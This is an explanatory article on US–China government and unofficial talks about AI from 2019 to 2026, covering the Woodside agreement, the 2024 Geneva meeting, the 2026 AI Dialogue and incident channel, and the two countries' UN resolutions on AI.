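# US–China talks on artificial intelligence: official channels and unofficial dialogues

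## What channels do the United States and China have for talking about AI?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Scholars and retired officials from the two countries began meeting privately in 2019 to discuss the dangers of the technology, and the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in May 2024. AI has also come up at the United Nations and at summits between the two presidents. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a standing government dialogue (the AI Dialogue) and a direct line by which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident (the incident channel). The two countries have no treaty on AI, and most of what they have agreed so far concerns when to meet and how to reach each other.

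The talks deal mainly with misuse, accidents and loss of control, and military escalation. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Suspicion remains, however. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

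An accident is harm that nobody intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that both governments need to know immediately when a model runs out of control or escapes. Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons or warning systems will turn an incident into a war by misreading events or acting faster than commanders can. The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use). Both governments name human control as the remedy, meaning that a person, not an AI system, must make certain decisions, but their texts differ on which ones.

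### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks like these by who takes part. Track I talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments. Track II talks are among private individuals, such as scientists, scholars and retired officials, who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside people from outside government.

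Only official (Track I) talks can produce a commitment. An official can accept a date, promise a notification or agree to open a phone line, and a ministry then has to act on it. But everything officials say counts as a national position, so they work from approved text and can't easily explore ideas. An American official who wonders aloud whether China might accept some limit comes close to proposing it. Delegations also tend to be made up of diplomats and trade negotiators, while the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities mostly work in companies, universities and a few government laboratories.

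In unofficial (Track II) talks, a professor or a retired general can ask an awkward question, get a frank answer and drop the matter if it goes badly. Technical points are also easier to explain there. An engineer can walk a counterpart through a test, and two groups can discover that they have been using a word such as "safety" to mean different things. Participants cannot promise anything, though, and they may misjudge what their own governments would accept. Many of the Chinese participants work for state universities or for institutes attached to ministries, which makes them less independent than most of the Americans but probably helps their notes reach officials more directly.

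In Track 1.5 talks, officials can hear arguments directly without putting an exchange between governments on the record. Afterward, they can recommend an idea at home or deny having considered it, but they cannot make binding commitments in the talks.

Some contacts fit none of these labels. On 23 October 2026 Wang Yi, speaking as China's foreign minister, discussed AI at a forum in northern China with John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, who both spoke for themselves. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang told them that the two countries should discuss globally applicable rules and standards, and they said they hoped for more cooperation. Such a conversation lets a minister reach people with an audience in the other country without committing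 anyone to anything.

Both governments also meet in multilateral bodies, above all the United Nations. China puts more weight on this than the United States does. When a reporter asked in late September whether the new AI Dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he added that Beijing would keep talking with Washington through the government dialogue "and other channels", which he did not specify.

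### Who speaks for each government

The White House prepares the summits through National Security Council staff and publishes the results. The State Department conducts ordinary diplomacy, including at the UN, and shared the lead with the White House at the 2024 meeting in Geneva. In 2026 much of the work has moved to the Treasury, because the AI talks developed within trade negotiations where Bessent leads the American side. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York, that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

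The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury. Commerce therefore has the most to offer a technical exchange, but it also administers the export controls, to which Beijing strongly objects. These US rules restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and computing services to China. In mid-November, days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Commerce tightened them again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

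In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry publishes summit outcomes and answers questions about them, and it led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The Commerce Ministry conducts the trade consultations. One of its spokespeople, He Yadong, announced on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

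Other Chinese agencies hold technical authority over AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology sets research policy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and its standards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China requires many generative AI services to register before they open to the public. The Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that coordinates foreign policy, ranks above the ministries. Wang Yi became its director in 2023 and also sits on the party's Political Bureau, so his remarks carry more weight than those of most foreign ministers.

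### From a private meeting to a presidential promise

Suppose a Track II group works out what a warning about a runaway AI system should contain. The participants write it up and brief officials they know. An official who likes the idea must persuade their own ministry to adopt it and other ministries not to block it. Negotiators then put it on the agenda for pre-summit talks and bargain over the wording. The presidents approve the result, and each government publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting. Someone then has to carry out the agreement by appointing a contact, installing the line and setting the date of the next session.

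The later stages of this route were fairly visible to the public in September 2026. On 7 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about reports that AI talks were a few weeks away and said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The trade delegations met in the United States on 19 and 20 September. China Daily headlined its report on the round *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent focused on the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi arrived for a state visit on 23 September, and by 26 September both governments had published what they had agreed.

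The early stages are much harder to see. Unofficial meetings are mostly confidential and ministries seldom credit outsiders, so others can't easily check when a Track II group suggests that a government policy began with its own paper. The commentary by 玉渊谭天 offers a glimpse. It draws on conversations with central participants in Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, as well as people close to the Chinese negotiators. The negotiating side told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete questions in November. According to the commentary, these might be a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents each side must report and how fast, and a wider forum in which more countries have a voice. It doesn't make clear how much of this came from the scholars or the negotiators.

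Outside experts also meet after summits to work on issues the leaders left unresolved. In early October, experts met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, to discuss practical steps for the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Most ideas probably fail early because no official takes them up, though nobody keeps a count. The failures the public can see come later, after talks are announced but before the work gets done. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. The two sides met once, in Geneva the following May, and announced no second round. The AI Dialogue of 2026 has not yet passed that stage either. Its next session was due in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what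 the two sides should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November nor Bessent's remarks on his return report that it took place.

### How to read a readout

Each government writes its own readout, so the first step is to compare them. The September texts on AI are short enough to compare almost word by word. The American text comes from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it next to the Chinese wording. The Chinese text is the seventh item in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

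Most of the wording in the two texts matches. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Such similar wording almost certainly means that negotiators agreed on the sentences, and it is the best evidence an outsider can get that an agreement exists.

The White House and Chinese versions differ slightly. The White House version presents the dialogue as already "established", while in the Chinese version the two countries "agree on the establishment" of it. The White House version says the next exchange will occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese version says "in November 2026". The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.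 Neither text names the ministry or department that will run the dialogue or answer the line. That omission matters more than the wording, since a commitment is easy to neglect when nobody is named as responsible for it.

In official statements, "agree", "will" and "establish" signal commitments, while "should", "call on", "stress" and "expect" express only wishes. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, Xi said that the countries "should" coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the remarks attributed to Trump do not mention AI. Even a commitment may lack a fixed deadline. In the Chinese list from September, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication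 "as soon as possible".

Some agreements have been reported by only one side. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese readout does not include this agreement. Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have given a military meaning to Xi's general remark about human control. His wording also varied during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major" military actions. Until China publishes something similar, it is safest to describe this as an American account of a spoken understanding. The same caution applies to Wang Yi's statement that the presidents agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, because the list his own ministry published does not include misuse.

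### Main events, 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University begin a dialogue on AI and international security | Track II |
| July and October 2023 | North American AI companies and Chinese experts meet in Geneva (the 2023 company talks) | Track II |
| October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in England | Track II |
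| 1–2 November 2023 | Both governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in England | Track I, many countries |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold government talks on AI | Presidential summit |
| March 2024 | Scientists meeting in Beijing propose red lines, capabilities or uses that no AI system should have | Track II |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts an American resolution on AI with China's support | United Nations |
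| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first intergovernmental meeting on AI (the Geneva meeting) | Track I |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese resolution on AI with American support | United Nations |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidential summit |
| July 2025 | Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Shanghai call for safeguards to keep advanced AI under human control | Track II |
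| 19–20 September 2026 | Trade delegations hold their first AI dialogue, in the United States | Track I |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit | Presidential summit |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Xi calls for AI to remain under human control | Presidential summit |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent says the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions | American account only |
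| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Presidential summit |

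## What came of the 2023 Woodside agreement and the 2024 Geneva meeting?

The first government talks on AI started as a proposal by two advisers, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, who met three times in 2023. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later said in a PBS interview that they had "teed up" the idea for their presidents. Biden and Xi approved it on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli Estate in Woodside, California, during their first meeting in a year.

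### Two versions of the Woodside agreement

The two governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed a need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on illegal drugs among the areas in which the presidents agreed to strengthen cooperation.

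The Chinese wording is firmer about holding talks but gives them no purpose and doesn't mention risk or safety. Elsewhere in the readout, Xi groups AI with climate change as an "emerging" area where the two countries have common interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the Chinese statement as the vaguer of the two and the AI agreement as modest, because nobody had made clear what form the talks would take. American officials could reasonably prepare for a meeting about safety, and Chinese officials for a meeting about AI in general, including China's access to American technology.

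That access was already in dispute at Woodside. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden said the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Both positions are in the published readouts, so both delegations must have expected them when they came up again in Geneva.

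The promises on military contacts were more concrete. Beijing had cut several military channels in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. At Woodside the presidents agreed to resume high-level military communication, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between defence officials, meetings under an agreement on maritime safety, and telephone calls between theatre commanders, who direct each country's forces in a region. They also set up the working group on drugs, mainly to reduce the flow of fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it, and promised more passenger flights. Most of the military channels had existed before, with known participants and a usual agenda, while officials had to create the AI talks from scratch.

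### Six months of preparation

Talks through the older channels came first. General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart by video on 21 December, and defence officials met in early January. When Sullivan and Wang reviewed progress in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, the drugs working group was due to start on 30 January, but the AI talks had no date. In a press call that the White House (2024) published, a senior official said only that they would probably take place "sometime in the spring".

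The accounts of Bangkok give the same season but again differ slightly in wording. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) refers to "a U.S.-China dialogue on AI". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) refers to the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism", which implies a series. Little can be concluded from this difference, because American officials also talked of later rounds. Still, before the talks began, the Chinese government had publicly described them as a continuing arrangement.

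Meanwhile, the dispute over technology continued. The American official on the press call repeated the administration's phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few of the most advanced technologies. Sullivan then signalled another round of export restrictions, possibly in the autumn, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

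Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed with Wang in Beijing on 26 April to hold the AI meeting. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024) lists it under the third point, alongside consultations on maritime affairs and the Asia-Pacific region. Blinken told reporters that the talks would take place in the coming weeks and cover "risks and safety concerns around advanced AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*.

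On Friday 10 May, American officials told reporters what they wanted from the meeting and kept expectations low. The talks would provide "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI" and let each side state its concerns directly, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024) reported that the delegations would discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety". The Americans planned to describe their system, which combined voluntary commitments by leading companies with required safety tests, according to SecurityWeek. They also intended to object to the Chinese military's growing use of AI. One official compared the meeting to American talks with the Soviet Union about avoiding nuclear war and said its results would shape later rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials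 head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

The officials ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI, and said that American "technology protection policies" were not open to negotiation. They expected no joint statement. The State Department had been pressing China to declare that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but when a reporter asked whether the delegation would prioritize this in Geneva, an official declined to "prejudge any specifics", according to BusinessLive (2024).

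China's Foreign Ministry announced a broader agenda. The two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item could cover almost any subject, including China's best-known concern, the export controls, which the Americans had just declared non-negotiable.

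### The meeting of 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

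The two governments' lists of participants match, and neither includes a defence ministry, even though the Americans planned to raise military AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government assigned the talks to its arms control specialists. Yang's department handles dealings with the United States, whatever the subject, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting at least partly as a matter of US–China relations.

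The two governments published separate summaries the next day and no joint text. In its summary, the White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the US delegation had spoken of the benefits of AI for developing countries and the need for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The White House did not specify the misuse, but the officials who briefed reporters beforehand had complained that China was deploying AI in its civilian, military and security sectors in ways that threatened the United States and its allies. The concern was therefore probably at least as much about the Chinese state as about criminals or careless companies.

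The Foreign Ministry published the Chinese summary on the social media account of Yang's department, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. The Chinese delegation said that AI should be people-centred and "beneficial, safe, and fair", and that the UN should lead in governing it. It also took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

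Four people who attended the meeting gave the *Los Angeles Times* a worse account of it than the summaries do (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them, and that the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic, almost theoretical worry and soon turned the conversation to export controls. They were recalling the meeting two years later, after the channel had lapsed, and the "high hopes" fit poorly with the cautious press call of 10 May. The Chinese summary confirms that Chinese officials protested the restrictions. It doesn't mention loss of control, which is consistent with the attendees' account but is far from proving it.

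### Why there was no second round

A second round looked likely at first. Soon after Geneva, Geopolitechs predicted another round because both governments had described the talks warmly and endorsed further contact. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, was more cautious, warning that neither side could fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship and that unrelated disputes might derail the talks.

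Sullivan and Wang met again near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), they agreed to a video call between theatre commanders and to a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The American readout (White House, 2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round. The commanders held their call in September, but the two governments never set a date for the AI talks.

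The Chinese readout gives no reason for the wait, but it includes Wang's demand that Washington stop suppressing China in trade, science and technology. Chinese commentators mostly blamed American competition. The state-run Global Times, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, cited observers who said Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a field of rivalry held back cooperation. Peng (2024), the director of a Chinese research centre on Asia, took a milder line in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, calling the first round a good beginning and a sign of common interests within a relationship dominated by strategic competition.

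Export controls reduced what Beijing could hope to gain from another meeting. Under one idea, "chips for safety", the United States would loosen its restrictions on advanced chips and China would accept stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, urges Washington to reject any such trade, as it did in 2024. If Chinese officials went to Geneva mainly to get the controls lifted, they left knowing that the Americans would not bargain. But the controls can't be the whole explanation, because they were already in force when Xi agreed to the talks, when Wang scheduled them and when he accepted a second round in August.

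China's handling of arms control talks supports the same conclusion. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that officials from the two countries discussed arms control in November 2023 and that China then declined to schedule a follow-up. Yet in the same months it went ahead with the AI meeting. So Beijing was willing to let a security dialogue stall after one session, but in the spring of 2024 it was still treating AI more favourably than nuclear weapons.

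American accounts focus more on how the two sides' worries differed. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He said they also thought less about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can), so American talk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to them. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang authorised the talks sincerely but saw them as a long process and felt much less urgency than American officials did.

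Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva meeting, doubts that China was as uninterested as it claimed. He thinks Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails at the frontier because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. But his evidence comes mostly from 2026, when Chinese engineers were reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, so it is weak evidence of what Yang Tao's delegation believed two years earlier. Sullivan's explanation fits 2024 better, though a delegation might also play down a risk to avoid accepting limits while China was behind.

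Commentators also blame the choice of delegates, but their accounts conflict. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Asia Society paper blames both sides, arguing that generalist diplomats and security staff ran the talks and that the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise. The official lists don't settle the matter, since they name agencies and only a few individuals. But they do show that Singer's contrast is too simple, because three of the Chinese agencies deal with research, industry and the regulation of AI, while Chhabra and Center held policy posts. It is likely that both delegations included some people who understood the technology and that neither delegation's leader had the authority to turn a technical discussion into policy.

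A poor choice of delegates can spoil a meeting without preventing the next one, and either government could have sent different people. Timing was harder to fix. The two sides took six months to get from Woodside to Geneva. At that pace, a second round agreed in late August 2024 would have taken place in late February 2025, a month after Biden left office, so the talks could have run out of time without either side refusing to meet. Chinese officials also had good reason to wait for the result of the November election, although none has said that they did. The election did not stop all business on AI, since Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima eleven days after the vote.

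The reason the channel ended after January 2025 is easier to establish. Sullivan says that he told Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem very interested. Sullivan had built the channel and has some reason to blame his successors, but the talks did stop. For the eight months before that, the best explanation is that the Geneva meeting had given Beijing little reason to hurry and the Biden administration ran out of time.

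### How far the meeting met its aims

Singer writes that the Geneva meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress", which is fair as a judgement on whether it made AI safer. But American officials had said in advance that they were not seeking an agreement, so the lack of one does not mean their plan failed. They had described four more modest aims: to exchange views on technical risks, to learn what each side meant by risk and safety, to state their concerns face to face, and to lay the groundwork for later rounds.

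Both summaries describe how each side explained its approach to AI risk. The delegations also exchanged complaints about misuse and restrictions, and these were blunt enough to appear in public.

The two sides probably did not come to understand each other's terms any better, since neither summary includes a shared definition or any sign that they had moved closer. If the attendees' account is right, the Americans at least learned that their counterparts did not take loss of control very seriously, which was useful to know before anyone drafted a proposal about it. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a similar argument from Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Speaking about the new round of talks planned in 2026, Chu said that even dialogue without agreements gives Washington "visibility into where China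 is going". By that standard Geneva had some use. But the standard counts only the benefit to Washington, and Chinese officials who heard an American diplomat praise talks as a way to find and exploit their "vulnerabilities" would have less reason to attend.

The Geneva meeting fell short of its own aims in laying groundwork. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" on AI and describes it as the two presidents' first substantive statement on the technology's security risks. There is little evidence that Geneva prepared the way for it, although the statement came only six months later. The State Department was already pressing China on the nuclear question before the May meeting, and neither summary of the meeting mentions nuclear weapons. Geneva may have helped officials get used to discussing AI, but the presidents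 could have agreed on the same statement without it.

The two sides left Geneva with no working group, no named contacts and no date for another meeting. The Asia Society paper argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on decisions, the presidents' support had produced "a channel, not a process". The new US administration did not keep the special envoy's post, which Center had held in an acting capacity.

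## Why did each country back the other's AI resolution at the United Nations?

In the months around the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese diplomats in New York found it much easier to agree. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted a US resolution on AI on 21 March 2024 and a Chinese one on 1 July. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. The most likely explanation is that doing so carried little risk, because the resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI, while refusing would have set either country apart from well over a hundred others.

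### What the two texts contain

The UN General Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), as resolution 78/265. It links AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims, such as ending hunger and improving health, that UN members set for 2030. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, finds that the resolution rests on two premises, that "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI will speed progress towards the goals and that badly designed or malicious AI could hold it back. The note traces the quoted phrase to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, so the Assembly endorsed language from American domestic policy.

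Most of the resolution lists steps that governments might take. The Assembly calls on them to help developing countries gain access to AI through funding, training and better digital infrastructure. It also encourages 17 kinds of domestic measure, including testing systems for risks before deployment, giving users a way to report faults and incidents, labelling AI-generated content and keeping human oversight of automated decisions. None of this is binding. The Assembly asks governments to act "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. According to the journal's note, the resolution makes no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no international body.

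The Chinese text became UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), and had more than 140 sponsors. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions it needs to use a technology. The resolution encourages members, especially the richer ones, to offer training, technical help, shared research and voluntary joint laboratories. It also asks the UN Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties developing countries face, which is about the only definite task in either resolution. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said Beijing had proposed the text because the gap in AI between the developed North and the developing South was widening (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

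According to *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (Lederer, 2024), 123 countries joined the United States on its resolution. The General Assembly adopted both the American and Chinese resolutions by consensus, without a vote. This means that no member objected, though some may have disagreed with parts of the text.

### The wording side by side

The American resolution, like the Chinese one, is largely about development, and the two lists of decisions open with the same words. Zhang Linghan, an expert on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, was therefore only half right to say that the United States emphasised "security" in its resolution and China "development", as reported in Global Times' *UN adopts Chinese resolution on closing AI gap* (2024).

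| Subject | 78/265 (American-led) | 78/311 (Chinese-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening decision | "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries" | The same words |
| Human rights | "respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle" of AI systems | "must be respected" |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Countries should "refrain from or cease" using it | No such clause |
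| Testing | "evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation of vulnerabilities and risks", including before deployment | No such clause |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | The same words |
| Business environment | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory", within a paragraph that begins with the private sector | The same adjectives, in a separate paragraph addressed to "the international community" |
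| Role of the UN | "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on AI | "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" |
| Military AI | Applies only to "the non-military domain" | "does not touch" military development or use |

The two countries disagreed on some issues despite the phrases their resolutions shared. Ten days before the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters on the day of adoption that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, and he called on Washington to lift them. The American delegation could hardly object to the phrase, since its own March resolution contained it, in a long paragraph about companies, competition and cooperation with civil society. The Chinese resolution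 puts the phrase in a separate paragraph addressed to the international community, which makes it much easier to quote against a government.

Technology transfer raises the same difficulty. In her speech before the March adoption, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that the United States understood "mutually agreed terms" to mean "a voluntary basis". On that reading, neither resolution obliges an American company to sell or share anything, or affects export controls.

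Human rights mattered most to the Americans. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the resolution made clear that rights and freedoms "must be central" to how people develop and use AI. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that no government should use AI to repress those rights. China could still back the resolution because the human rights clause names no practice and leaves each government to judge its own systems. According to the journal's note, China had issued rules in July 2023 forbidding generative AI to produce content that incites subversion or damages the national image, and nothing suggests that Beijing thought the resolution would require it to change them.

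### How co-sponsorship works

China joined the sponsors of the American resolution after the draft was published. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, and China was not among them. It was also not among the early backers that issued the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) three days later. Governments can still become sponsors by notifying the UN Secretariat up to the day of the decision, and on 21 March a Secretariat official read out the countries that had joined since the draft, including China. The Assembly then adopted the resolution without objection, and no Chinese delegate had to speak.

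Sponsoring a resolution doesn't oblige a country to pay for anything or report on progress, but it is still a choice. American officials said they had negotiated the text with Russia and Cuba as well as China, and Russia let it pass without becoming a sponsor. China could have done the same. Its decision to sponsor the resolution, which Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described as coming "at the last minute", was therefore a small gesture of goodwill, or at least of interest in having the favour returned.

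In their statements, the two delegations gave clearer reasons for writing their own resolutions than for signing each other's. Sullivan, speaking for Washington, stressed American leadership at the UN and a "baseline set of principles" for AI. China's support helped with both, since principles that China had endorsed could not easily be seen as purely Western. The Chinese draft, which arrived a few months later, offered help to the same developing countries whose support the Americans had just spent nearly four months gathering, so opposing it would have undone some of that work. Signing it only required the United States to accept phrases, most of which it had already used.

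Beijing gained its own resolution and a claim to speak for poorer countries. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said the text would increase the "representation and say" of developing countries, and she commended the United States for taking part in the consultations. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and said China was "very appreciative" of the American role. But this goodwill did not extend to the main dispute, and in the same session with reporters he attacked the Treasury's investment rule.

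Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" over AI. Lederer thought the two rivals had been cooperating on important first steps. Both descriptions fit, because the delegations negotiated the wording with each other and each did so to strengthen its own position with other countries.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. Members adopted this resolution by consensus too, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China,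 the bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations.

Donald Trump had returned to office by then, and his administration let the resolution through, although it was willing to oppose a resolution alone. At the same meeting, the American representative demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

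The American position hardened when the Secretary-General proposed the panel's members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. According to the United Nations record, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote.

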